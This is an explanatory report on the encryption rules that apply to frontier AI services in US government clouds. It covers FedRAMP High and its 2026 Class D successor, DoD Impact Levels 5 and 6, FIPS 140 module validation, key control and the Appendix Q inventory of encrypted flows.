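# Encryption requirements for frontier AI in US government clouds: FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Levels 5 and 6

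## What are FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Levels?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's common scheme for checking the security of commercial cloud services before federal agencies use them. FedRAMP High is its strictest set of requirements, for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. The Defense Department has its own scale, the Impact Levels, which builds on FedRAMP. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data, including data from unclassified national security systems (government systems for intelligence, military command and similar work). Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to Secret. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally supply frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, to US agencies through cloud services approved under FedRAMP High, an Impact Level,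 or both, and both kinds of approval include rules on encryption.

It is less obvious whether the same rules also cover the machines the companies use to train their models. That depends on what the government approves when it approves a cloud service.

### Encryption, keys and modules

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who holds the key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network, using a fresh key that the two computers agree on when they connect. Encryption at rest protects data stored on a disk or a backup. Neither protects data in use, because a processor ordinarily needs readable data to compute on. A server therefore decrypts incoming data, works on it in memory, and encrypts the result before sending it out.

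The standard ciphers are public and very strong, so a sensible attacker targets the keys instead. Security therefore depends heavily on who creates a key, where it is stored and who can use it. A cloud provider can manage the keys for its customers, or it can offer customer-controlled keys, which the customer creates, manages and can destroy without the provider. Either party can store keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

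A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles the keys. Even a good cipher gives little protection if the module is flawed, for instance if it generates keys that an attacker can guess. The federal government therefore has modules tested against a standard called FIPS 140 and issues a certificate to those that pass, a process called FIPS 140 validation. The certificate covers only the module, not the rest of the product that uses it.

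### Training a model and running it

A company trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of linked accelerators, which are specialised chips for AI computing, over weeks or months. This adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The chips and storage used for training are called the training cluster.

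To run the model, the operator loads a finished copy of the weights onto servers. Users send in questions and documents, and the servers send back answers without changing the weights. A government deployment is a copy of the model run this way for government users inside an authorized cloud service.

A training cluster holds the company's own valuable weights, data and methods. A government deployment also holds a copy of the weights, along with whatever officials and soldiers type into it. FedRAMP and the Impact Levels both base their requirements on the government's information.

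### How a cloud service gets approved

An agency first assesses its data under a federal standard called FIPS 199. It asks how much harm would follow if the information in a system leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, and grades each of the three as low, moderate or high. Under a second standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole system, as FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains. A flood-warning system might hold only public data and still be graded high, because people could die if it went down.

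Each grade has a baseline, which is a list of required controls. A control is a safeguard from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. FedRAMP has its own versions of the baselines for cloud services. A higher baseline adds controls and tightens existing ones. For example, when an employee leaves a cloud provider, the provider has four hours to deal with that person's access under FedRAMP Moderate and one hour under FedRAMP High, according to the comparison in Schellman's *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024). The encryption requirements are controls in the same catalogue.

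The provider documents how it meets each control, and an outside firm, called a third-party assessment organization, tests whether it does. The provider chooses and hires this firm. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) explains that an accreditation body vets the assessors and FedRAMP makes the final decision on whether to approve them. The assessor examines only the systems inside the agreed authorization boundary.

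The finished package goes to FedRAMP, where other agencies can reuse it. This reuse is the scheme's main attraction, because a provider goes through one large assessment instead of dozens. But FedRAMP's approval does not by itself authorize an agency to use a service. Each agency's authorizing official must still sign an authorization to operate for the agency's own system and accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP tells agencies to judge each service against their own configuration, data and mission.

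According to FedRAMP's guidance, a commercial cloud service is usually a component that a federal system uses rather than a federal information system. The laws and policies for federal systems apply to the service itself only if the government built it or the provider runs it on the government's behalf under an explicit contract. The duties therefore depend on the particular service and how it is used, and do not extend to everything else the company owns.

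### The Defense Department's scale

The Defense Department builds on the FedRAMP work with a two-step process set out in DISA's guide. In the first step, DISA judges whether a service is secure enough to hold defense data and grants it a provisional authorization at a given Impact Level. The outside assessor tests the department's additional requirements, DISA's staff write up the overall risk, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to sign. From IL4 upward, a provider also needs a defense body to sponsor it. In the second step, the mission owner, the defense body that wants to use the service, has its own authorizing official accept the risk for its own system.

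The Defense Department's contracting rule, *239.7602-1 General*, bars contracting officers from buying a provider's cloud services unless the provider has a provisional authorization at the right level. The listed exceptions include a waiver from the department's chief information officer.

A provisional authorization applies to a specific service, not to the company that sells it. For example, according to AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, Amazon's ordinary US regions are authorized at IL2, its GovCloud regions at IL2, IL4 and IL5, and its Secret Region at IL6. A software product hosted in another company's authorized cloud inherits the controls of the underlying infrastructure, but DISA still requires the product to earn its own authorization. A product can also appear in DISA's catalogue beside an Impact Level without being authorized for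 operational use. The spring 2025 listing notes this for some products that hold only a permission to test.

The table lists the four levels from DISA's January 2025 guide. It uses three terms that need defining. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. "FedRAMP+" is DISA's name for the controls and stricter settings it adds to a FedRAMP baseline. An overlay is an additional set of controls for a particular kind of data, drawn from CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction on national security systems.

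| Level | Data covered | FedRAMP baseline beneath | What the Defense Department adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and some nonpublic data of low sensitivity that is not CUI | Moderate or High | No further controls; the FedRAMP approval counts as the authorization |
| IL4 | CUI and other mission data | Moderate or High | On Moderate: FedRAMP+ controls and any overlays the data call for. On High: readiness requirements and a review of the provider's staff-clearance policy, with FedRAMP+ and overlays where the mission needs them |
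| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection than IL4 offers; unclassified data of national security systems | High | FedRAMP+ controls and overlays, set for high confidentiality and integrity; a further set of controls for national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | High | The controls for national security systems, an overlay for classified data, and separate infrastructure on the department's Secret-level network |

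The Impact Levels skip 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels of an earlier six-level scheme into levels 2 and 4 and kept the old numbers (Knox Systems, *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, 2026).

Despite their name, the Impact Levels sort data more by kind than by the harm a leak would do. DISA's definitions of IL4, IL5 and IL6 all use the same phrase, a "serious adverse effect", for the damage from disclosure of unclassified data. A system moves from IL4 to IL5 if it belongs to a national security system, or if the data's owner or a law requires more protection for the data. The work required can also differ considerably between two IL5 products. Schellman, an assessment firm, estimates that the department may impose about 178 additional controls and settings on an IL5 service that counts as a national security system, and notes that most IL5 services do not count as one.

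An IL6 service must run on infrastructure entirely separate from the provider's other systems, and only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer one. DISA does not consider such a service commercially available, although it expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells to other customers. The guide does not cover data above Secret, for which the intelligence agencies have their own approved clouds.

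DISA says that Impact Levels are "a DOD construct only" and that it is wrong to attach their numbers to FedRAMP, so there is no such thing as "FedRAMP IL5". Vendors and journalists often confuse the two schemes, partly because the FIPS 199 grades of low, moderate and high are also called impact levels. A service with FedRAMP High approval already meets most of the requirements for IL4, but for IL5 the approval is only the starting point.

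### FedRAMP's new names in 2026

Much of the FedRAMP vocabulary above is being phased out. On 25 June 2026 the programme launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both of its routes to approval, as Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) reports. The older route is Rev5, named after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue, and the newer, faster one is 20x. FedRAMP now calls its authorizations "certifications", and providers must submit quarterly reports to keep them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

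FedRAMP certifications come in four classes, A to D. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes Class C as the closest equivalent of the old Moderate level, and Class D of the old High. FedRAMP uses the classes in the same way. Its help pages now list the Rev5 control baselines under Classes B, C and D, and a spring preview of its new website used the phrase "Class D (High)". So for a service on the Rev5 route, "FedRAMP High" in late 2026 means Class D.

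FedRAMP does not treat its new classes as direct equivalents of the old baselines. It says a class measures how much evidence a provider has committed to supply about its service and how often, and is "not aligned to how secure" the service is. Some companies with excellent security will settle for Class A or B because the paperwork for a higher class is expensive. FedRAMP presumes that Class D is adequate for most agency systems at any impact level, except classified ones, but it also accepts Class C for some high-impact systems if the agency adds its own safeguards. Under the new scheme, an agency could therefore put high-impact data on a service that never went through the High baseline, though it is unclear whether many authorizing officials will be willing to approve that.

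Under Rev5, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control, while the 20x route requires measured results against a set of "Key Security Indicators", with automated tools that keep checking the live system. FedRAMP designed 20x for companies with modern cloud software that want to sell agencies their ordinary commercial product rather than a special government edition. A provider can also apply directly to FedRAMP, whereas the traditional path requires an agency to sponsor it and review the package first. FedRAMP (2026) told providers in July that a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit report, is enough to apply for the entry-level Class A.

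The 20x route does not yet reach FedRAMP High. The AI search company Perplexity received the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules in the autumn of 2026, and Will found no 20x certification at Class D at the start of November. According to the spring preview of FedRAMP's site, 20x was closed to providers that sought Class D or ran their own infrastructure. The security firm Coalfire expects Class D to open in 2027 (*FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C pipelines are open*). So a 20x certification announced in 2026 is not FedRAMP High, and services that hold High obtained it through Rev5. Crowell & Moring expect Rev5 status to end by the close of 2028. That would give those services about two years to move to 20x, which is not yet open to them.

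### Which defense guide is in force

The Defense Department has also reorganized its cloud security rules. For years they were in a single document, the Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, whose first three releases came out in 2015, 2016 and 2017 (Rice, 2018, *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*). In June 2024, DISA replaced it with separate guides for cloud providers and mission owners and moved both to the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue (ExecutiveGov, 2024). The numbering restarted at Version 1, Release 1, so "Version 1, Release 3" on a vendor's website might mean a document from 2017 or one from 2025. According to Schellman, providers that already held IL5 or IL6 authorizations had until the end of 2025 to meet the new requirements.

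The provider guide of 30 January 2025 is Version 1, Release 2, and is probably no longer the latest. DISA revises these documents often, and one of the companion guides for mission owners, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), had reached Release 3 by August 2025. Knox Systems, which sells hosting in a pre-authorized government cloud, says the current rulebook is Release 6, dated December 2025. That may well be right, but Knox uses the old name of the single guide for it, and its description of IL2 conflicts with DISA's. Knox says IL2 services are physically separated from non-federal customers, whereas DISA's January 2025 text allows them to share an environment with the general public. The release number is worth checking against DISA's document library before anyone relies on it.

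The January 2025 guide also predates FedRAMP's new vocabulary. It refers to Moderate and High baselines throughout, so anyone comparing a defense authorization with a 2026 FedRAMP certification has to translate between the two sets of terms. Its preferred path to a provisional authorization still goes through the Joint Authorization Board, which a new FedRAMP Board replaced in 2024. The contracting rule normally holds a provider to the version of the guide in effect when the department issued its solicitation, so two services that both hold IL5 may be held to different versions.

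## What encryption does FedRAMP High require?

FedRAMP High requires a provider to protect government data in transit and in storage, and to encrypt it with cryptographic modules that have passed federal testing. It does not require customer-controlled keys, and none of its encryption controls covers data in use. In the 2023 baselines, the encryption controls were almost the same at Low and Moderate. Of the controls discussed here, only the one about lost keys applied solely to High.

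Many controls in the NIST catalogue have blanks for an organization to fill in, such as a deadline or a choice between options. FedRAMP filled in most of the encryption blanks in its 2023 High baseline (410 controls, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*). Under the Consolidated Rules for 2026, FedRAMP's new control list, *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, keeps all of these encryption controls in Class D, the successor to High, but leaves most of the choices to the provider. In the table, a number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an addition to the main control.

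| Control | High baseline of 2023 | Class D under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8, data in transit | Protect both confidentiality and integrity | Provider selects confidentiality, integrity or both |
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Encryption must prevent disclosure and detect changes | Provider selects one or both |
| SC-12, keys | Manage keys "in accordance with Federal requirements" | Provider defines the requirements |
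| SC-12(1), lost keys | Keep information available if users lose their keys | Unchanged |
| SC-13, kind of cryptography | "FIPS-validated or NSA-approved cryptography" | Follow FedRAMP's separate rules on cryptographic modules |
| SC-28, data at rest | Protect both confidentiality and integrity | Provider selects confidentiality, integrity or both |
| SC-28(1), encryption at rest | Encrypt on every component that stores federal or system data needing Moderate or High protection | Provider defines the components and the information |

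Both columns matter in December 2026. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), which sets separate rules on modules, became optional for providers on the Rev5 route on 4 July 2026. From 1 January 2027 it will be mandatory for new applicants and for existing certificate holders, who have a grace period until 1 June. Services that already hold FedRAMP High were assessed against the left-hand column, and most are probably still working to it.

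Crowell & Moring describes the approach behind the new rules as outcome-based, meaning that providers define and justify their own methods instead of following FedRAMP's prescriptions. In theory, a provider could now choose to protect only the integrity of its traffic and not its confidentiality. An agency would probably refuse that for sensitive data, but its staff would notice only if they read what the provider had filled in.

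### Data in transit

Under the 2023 values for SC-8, nobody should be able to read data crossing a network, or alter it without the receiver noticing. SC-8(1) specifies encryption as the means. Modern protocols such as TLS, which secures ordinary web traffic, encrypt the data and attach a check value that won't match if anyone has changed it.

According to *FedRAMP in Five* (2020), a blog post by the consultancy InfusionPoints, FedRAMP's office used to ask providers, under SC-8, to encrypt all traffic that crossed their system's boundary and some important streams inside it. By early 2020, the office had begun to ask them to encrypt traffic inside the boundary too, wherever the protocol supported it.

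FedRAMP removed the ambiguity in its 2023 baseline by writing that "this control applies to all data in transit". Its examples include traffic between compute instances (the virtual machines and containers that run software), from an instance to storage, and to an instance from a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers. They also include backups sent to storage, copies sent between data centres, and logs sent to management tools. In an AI service, the control would cover a user's question at each hop between the public entrance and the server that runs the model. The examples do not mention the links between accelerators.

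For each data flow, FedRAMP let the provider choose encryption under SC-8(1), physical protection under SC-8(5), or a combination of the two, though it "strongly encouraged" encryption. Physical protection meant keeping the data inside a controlled access area (a space with tightly restricted entry) or sending it through a protected distribution system (cabling in a hardened or alarmed conduit that starts and ends in such an area).

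A provider that chose the physical route had to add seven physical-security enhancements from the NIST catalogue to its security plan, including round-the-clock guards and video surveillance. Large cloud data centres already have much of this, so the physical option was realistic for traffic that never leaves the building. It is attractive where encryption would slow down a very fast internal network. But physical security only stops someone from tapping a cable, not an intruder who has broken into another machine on the same network, which is the more likely attack for most cloud services.

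The 2026 rules give much less support for the physical option. SC-8(5) is not in the baseline for any class, and FedRAMP has dropped the guidance that offered it as a substitute for SC-8(1), which remains in Classes B, C and D. A Class D provider that relies on guarded rooms would presumably have to justify them to its assessor as an alternative way of meeting SC-8(1).

Many AI products run on another company's cloud, but renting authorized infrastructure does not by itself satisfy SC-8 or SC-28. FedRAMP warns that many infrastructure services do not encrypt traffic or storage until the customer configures and enables encryption. The company selling the AI product has to verify that this has been done.

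### Data at rest

The 2023 value for SC-28(1) covers "all information system components storing Federal data or system data" that needs protection at the Moderate or High level. Including "system data" extends the requirement beyond the files a customer uploads to data the service itself keeps, such as configuration settings. The provider still has to list the information it is protecting.

FedRAMP does not dictate the layer at which to encrypt, but the choice greatly affects how well the data is protected. Full-disk encryption protects a lost laptop. It protects a running server much less, because the disk is already unlocked and any program with permission to open the files can read them. For a database with a single customer, FedRAMP suggests that file-system encryption would often protect better against an intruder on the operating system. For a database shared by many customers, it suggests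 encrypting individual records with a separate key for each customer, so that a stolen key exposes only one customer's data.

These are suggestions, and a service that uses only full-disk encryption could still satisfy the control. "Encrypted at rest" on a vendor's website therefore means little unless the reader also knows which layer is encrypted and who can use the key.

Ordinary disk encryption hides data but does not reliably reveal tampering, so a provider that must protect both confidentiality and integrity usually also needs checksums, digital signatures or a similar measure. FedRAMP (2025) accepts in its policy on cryptographic modules that signing is one way to verify integrity and that other methods may suit some situations better.

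### Keys

Under SC-12, providers must manage keys according to federal requirements, for which they must consult the NIST publications that the catalogue lists. FedRAMP's guidance adds one rule, that providers may use wildcard certificates (valid for any server name under a domain) within their systems but not on connections that customers use from outside.

Only High includes the enhancement SC-12(1), which requires the provider to keep information available when users lose their encryption keys. If a user loses the only copy of a key, the data encrypted with it can no longer be read. In practice, the provider therefore tends to need a backup key or a recovery procedure. This makes secrecy slightly harder to maintain, because each additional copy of a key could be stolen.

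FedRAMP leaves two important enhancements in the NIST catalogue out of every baseline, including High. SC-12(6) has an organization keep physical control of the keys when an outside provider encrypts its stored data. SC-28(3) calls for protected storage of keys, with a hardware-protected store as the option. At High, a cloud provider may therefore create, hold and use the keys on the customer's behalf, all in software. This kind of encryption protects government data if someone steals a disk, but not from the provider or from an attacker who has taken over the provider's key-management system. The Defense Department asks for more control over keys at IL5 and IL6.

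### What counts as encryption: FIPS 140 validation

SC-13 governs the kind of cryptography used. The 2023 value allows FIPS-validated cryptography, which most commercial cloud services use, and NSA-approved cryptography, a label for products that the National Security Agency accepts for national security systems. Besides encryption, FedRAMP applies the control to hashing (computing a short fingerprint of some data), random number generation, key generation and one-time login codes. At a minimum, the control applies to the cryptography that protects audit logs, backups, passwords and storage media in transport.

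FIPS 140 validation involves two kinds of certificate, one for algorithms and one for the module that contains them. A module goes through these steps:

1. The developer draws a boundary around the exact code or hardware that counts as the module.
2. The algorithms go through NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program. A NIST server supplies test inputs, the implementation computes the answers, and the server checks them. NIST then issues an algorithm certificate.
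3. An independent, accredited laboratory tests the whole module. It checks how the module generates and handles keys, for example, and it does so on particular operating systems and hardware. During this stage the module appears on NIST's *IUT List*, short for "implementation under test".
4. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The module moves to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Review begins once the laboratory has paid a fee and a reviewer is free, and questions then go back and forth between the programme, the laboratory and the vendor.
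5. NIST issues the module certificate and places it on the active list, normally for five years. After that the certificate becomes historical.

The queue for FIPS 140 validation is long. One Intel module spent at least 341 days on the in-process list between June 2025 and May 2026, including 250 days waiting for its review to start, according to sec-certs' tracking page, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) publishes a certificate for each validated module. Certificate 5581 covers the cryptographic library of the programming language Go and is active under FIPS 140-3 until 12 November 2031. It lists AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, with a separate algorithm certificate, A8028. The module's overall grade is Level 1, the lowest of four, and physical security does not apply because the module is software. FedRAMP's SC-13 value sets no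 minimum level, so a Level 1 library is sufficient.

The Go certificate also holds only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that a user loads from outside. A company could therefore run a validated module and still get poor protection if it leaves the approved mode off or loads weak keys.

A claim of "AES-256 encryption" does not meet the requirement, because AES-256 is only the name of a cipher, and a flawed module can undermine any cipher. NIST has long held that a product does not satisfy the standard just by implementing an approved algorithm and obtaining a certificate for that algorithm. The whole module needs its own certificate. NIST treats data encrypted by a non-validated module as unprotected for federal purposes.

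That last position is too harsh as engineering, since plenty of unvalidated software encrypts data well and lacking a certificate does not make it easier to attack. But the rule makes sense for a buyer who cannot inspect the code and wants an independent party to do it. Even specialists confuse the two certificates. The opening of FedRAMP's 2025 policy mistakenly credits the algorithm programme with validating modules. The same policy bars providers from using vague phrases such as "FIPS compliant" in their representations to FedRAMP, because the phrase can mean anything from a full module certificate to a menu setting.

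In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) points out that a module running on a different operating system kernel or container base is no longer in the configuration that the laboratory tested, even where the programme's rules allow the move. He adds that it can be hard to know which module a product uses, because a single program may contain several copies of the OpenSSL library, built in by different suppliers. Updating the server's copy changes none of them.

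### The end of FIPS 140-2

Until recently, many certificates in use were for the older standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, and from April 2022 it accepted only FIPS 140-2 reports that left a certificate's expiry date unchanged. It scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that day that they had moved as planned.

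Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that FIPS 140-2 modules keep running after the sunset, but that NIST tells agencies they "should not include" historical modules in new procurements. Gervis's *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (2025) likewise told vendors that they could no longer rely on FIPS 140-2 certificates to support new federal purchases. Both write for companies with a commercial interest in the changeover, but NIST's timetable supports them on this point.

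From 2027, FedRAMP will require providers of High (Class D) services to use modules with active validations, or newer versions of such modules. Read literally, "active" excludes modules that have only a FIPS 140-2 certificate, as well as updated versions of them. Existing Rev5 providers that still depend on these modules appear to have until 1 June 2027, when the grace period ends, to replace them.

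There are fewer FIPS 140-3 modules to choose from. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began, but Hurst found 854 records for FIPS 140-3 modules in December 2026.

### When a validated module needs a patch

A certificate covers a particular version of a module. If the developer fixes a bug, the new version has no certificate until it goes through the process again. Hurst gives the example of OpenSSL 3.5, which came out in April 2025. Its cryptographic module received a certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later.

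Attackers exploit vulnerabilities sooner than that. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024), published when FedRAMP first proposed a policy on the problem, cited figures from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, attackers were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Cryptographic software has had well-known flaws too, including Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL.

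FedRAMP's own baseline created the conflict, because control SC-13 required validated modules while control SI-2 required providers to install security updates within 30 days of release. A provider with a flawed module could comply with only one. Under the 2023 guidance on SC-13, a provider could move to an unvalidated version if the validated one had a known vulnerability in a feature the provider was using, the new version fixed it, and the new version was with NIST for validation. The provider also had to record the gap in its plan of action and milestones, the running list of known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them.

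The FedRAMP Board approved a broader answer on 16 January 2025, version 1.1 of its policy on cryptographic modules. Under it, FedRAMP recognizes two ways of keeping module software current:

- A provider on an **update stream** installs the latest patches and versions, whether or not they have been validated yet.
- A provider on a **validated module stream** installs only versions that have a certificate, even when newer ones exist.

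Each provider must weigh the risks, choose one as its default and record the choice in its security plan. FedRAMP encourages the update stream. It argues mainly that a known vulnerability is usually more dangerous than a missing certificate, particularly when the new version differs only slightly from a certified one. It adds that keeping a module at its certified version can prevent updates to other parts of the operating system that depend on it, and those parts may also have serious flaws.

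FedRAMP acknowledges that there are also reasons to wait for an update to be certified. Laboratory testing can find unknown weaknesses in an implementation, and a provider can sometimes block a known flaw by other means while it waits. The policy therefore leaves room for judgement. However, if an update would remove a newly discovered vulnerability, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, whether or not it has a certificate. If the provider cannot update, it must record a plan for dealing with the flaw.

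Providers that use the update stream must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to the CMVP for testing within six months of release. Providers that run unvalidated modules not derived from validated ones must plan a move to validated modules, and their assessor must examine the unvalidated ones comprehensively.

Even so, a provider that takes six months to submit its code and then waits as long as the Intel module did can comply with the policy while running High workloads for about 17 months on code that NIST has not validated. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for faster patching, but it means that "uses FIPS-validated cryptography" may describe an earlier version of the software now running.

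FedRAMP also lists cases where encryption does not have to use a validated module. If two layers of encryption protect the same data, it may be enough for one to use a validated module. A provider does not need one when it deals with outsiders who cannot support it, such as members of the public with their own phones. FedRAMP also does not require validated modules "where federal systems or information are not involved".

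### The module rule from 20x to Class D

FedRAMP rewrote the policy in a much shorter form for its newer 20x route. The first version, FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules* (2025), appeared in November 2025. It required providers at every level to document the modules that protect federal customer data and whether each was validated or belonged to the update stream of a validated module. But using such modules was a "SHOULD" at Moderate and a "MUST" only at High. FedRAMP reasoned that not all Moderate data is sensitive, so providers and agencies could make their own decisions about the risk, provided that the provider documented its reasons.

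The Consolidated Rules extended this approach to the Rev5 route. The rule on use is now a "MAY" for Classes A and B and a "SHOULD" for Class C. Class D providers "MUST use cryptographic modules or update streams of cryptographic modules with active validations" whenever they use cryptography to protect federal customer data. Documentation remains a "MUST" for all classes. The new rules do not repeat the six-month deadline for submitting major versions.

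The 2023 baselines required validated encryption at all three levels, but it is now a firm requirement only in Class D. Agencies that put high-impact data on a Class C service therefore have to check the provider's list of modules to see whether the encryption is validated.

On 5 October 2026 FedRAMP added a note limiting what update streams cover. Algorithms first added in a new version do not count as covered, because no laboratory has validated them in that module. The note affects post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. OpenSSL 3.5 introduced the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Under the note, a Class D provider could not have relied on either through the update stream during the 19 months before the certificate arrived. Few alternatives exist even now. Hurst found that 23 of the 854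 FIPS 140-3 records cover at least one of the two algorithms, 17 for software and six for HSMs.

### Appendix Q, the table of encrypted flows

The main evidence for all these controls is the provider's system security plan. For each control, the provider states who is responsible, how far it has implemented the control, and whether it does the work itself, leaves it to the customer or inherits the control from another authorized service. The provider also describes its solution in its own words. An attachment called Appendix Q gives the details of the encryption in separate tables for data in transit, data at rest and other uses such as login tokens, with one line for each data flow or store.

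FedRAMP's (2023) blank form contains invented examples. The one below covers traffic between application servers and a database, and is shown with its rows and columns swapped.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | All application servers |
| Source certificate number | None |
| Source vendor and module | CentOS 7.9, OpenSSL 1.0.1 |
| Destination | PostgreSQL (a database) |
| Destination certificate number | 3980 |
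| Destination vendor and module | Canonical Ltd., Ubuntu 18.04 OpenSSH Server |
| Usage | Application servers to common database |
| Notes | Plans to move to RHEL 8 (Red Hat's Linux system); see item 111 in the plan of action and milestones |

The form also has tick-boxes for the TLS version and for whether the module runs in FIPS mode. The database's end of this connection has a certificate but the application servers' end does not, so the connection falls short of SC-13. The provider admits this and cites its plan to fix it. In other examples, a Windows server's local storage uses a module whose certificate has become historical, with a plan to upgrade, and a set of Amazon storage buckets relies on keys in Amazon's own HSMs. Providers write "No FIPS" where encryption lacks validation and "Unencrypted" where there is none. Appendix Q is therefore an inventory, and completing it does not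 show that everything listed complies. The agency's authorizing official has to decide whether the gaps are acceptable.

Under the 2025 policy, the assessor must verify that the table is accurate, and FedRAMP's reviewers must check that the assessor did so. Providers also include module versions in the monitoring data they send to agencies. For a module inherited from another authorized service, FedRAMP lets the provider enter that service's FedRAMP identifier instead of a certificate number. The Appendix Q for an AI product hosted on a large cloud might therefore refer mostly to the cloud provider's own documents, where an official would have to look for the certificate numbers.

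For Class D, FedRAMP (2026) requires applicants to supply an independent assessment completed within the previous three months and a package that the provider has verified within the previous seven days.

Appendix Q may not last. FedRAMP now labels the security-plan template that includes it "LEGACY". Under the 2026 rule, providers are to list modules for each service, or for each group of services that use the same ones, but need not list each flow separately. Unless a provider volunteers more, the list could show an agency which modules a service uses but not which of its internal connections are unencrypted.

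## What do Impact Levels 5 and 6 add?

The Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP High mostly concern who holds the keys, which route traffic takes to the cloud and who else may use the same hardware. They add little on ciphers and modules. IL6 also requires a closed Secret network and special cryptography for data that leaves it.

Several of these rules start below IL5. In its January 2025 guide for providers, DISA applies its rules on encryption keys to every Impact Level and sends IL4 and IL5 traffic through the same gateways. For encryption and isolation, IL5 mainly adds stricter separation from other customers and a requirement that the service keep working if the department cuts its network off from the internet.

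### Control of the keys

FedRAMP High allows a provider to hold the keys that protect its customers' data. DISA wants the department to hold those keys. Mission systems at all levels must be able to encrypt stored data "with exclusive DOD control of encryption keys and key management", although this is just a recommendation for IL2 systems that hold only public data.

The mission owner must encrypt data in three places:

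- the virtual hard drives of its virtual machines
- mass storage, whether block by block or file by file
- database records, if anyone else shares control of the database

The rule on database records is there because disk encryption does not stop whoever runs the database software from reading its tables.

Encryption that protects CUI must use FIPS-validated modules of at least Level 1, running in their approved mode. The January 2025 text allows FIPS 140-2 or 140-3, but it predates NIST's move of the FIPS 140-2 certificates to the historical list.

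The mission owner must control the keys from their creation to their destruction. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), the companion guide for customers, lists the same three ways to do this as the provider guide:

- **Keys on the department's own network.** The mission owner runs HSMs or key servers inside the Defense Information Systems Network (DISN), the department's global network.
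- **A dedicated HSM in the cloud.** The provider supplies the device, but only the mission owner manages it.
- **A key management service evaluated by the National Security Agency (NSA).** The provider runs a shared service in which customers manage their own keys and the provider cannot get at them.

The first option keeps the keys furthest from the provider, but it is awkward if software in the cloud has to process the data, because that software needs a key to decrypt it. The third option is the most convenient but requires the most trust in the provider, because the provider writes and runs the software that is supposed to prevent its own access to the keys.

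At IL4, IL5 and IL6, both guides also add SC-12(6), the enhancement on physical control of keys that FedRAMP leaves out of its baselines. DISA apparently accepts a key service on the provider's own hardware if the service reliably blocks the provider's access, even though SC-12(6), read literally, would seem to rule that out. The evidence is that DISA cites SC-12(6) when it describes such services to mission owners.

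Some cloud applications cannot work with customer-controlled keys. The mission owner must then analyse the risk with the data owners before moving anything into the service. The analysis must include the possibility that there is no reliable way to clean up misplaced data or to make sure the data is destroyed when the contract ends. The mission owner's authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk.

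Exclusive key control is therefore a strong default that allows exceptions. DISA assesses what each service can do and documents it as part of the provisional authorization, but a buyer cannot tell from the label "IL5" who holds the keys.

For finished applications that the provider runs itself, DISA expects FIPS-validated encryption at rest, with keys that only the mission owner controls. The rule covers only data the service keeps, not data it processes in real time and discards. It would cover a chat service's saved conversation history, but not questions the service discards after answering.

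DISA claims only that customer-controlled keys limit the threat from the provider's staff and outside hackers by increasing the work needed to reach unencrypted data. They don't eliminate it, because software in the cloud still has to decrypt data to use it, and someone with deep enough access to the server could try to read it then.

### Key services and the NSA evaluation

A shared key service holds keys for many customers, so a single flaw could expose all of them. DISA therefore requires FIPS validation for the service's software modules and FIPS validation at Level 3, which includes protection against physical tampering, for its HSMs. The components must also comply with any applicable Protection Profiles. These are lists of security requirements for types of product, published by the National Information Assurance Partnership, a US government programme that oversees the evaluation of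 commercial products.

The provider must encrypt customers' keys in storage and protect them as they move around inside the cloud. Only the process that needs an unencrypted key may have access to it, and the key may stay in memory no longer than necessary. The provider must also:

- keep the processes that handle customers' keys separate from other processes
- have ways to detect both deliberate and accidental threats from its own staff
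- let customers import keys into the cloud and export them again
- delete a customer's keys on demand

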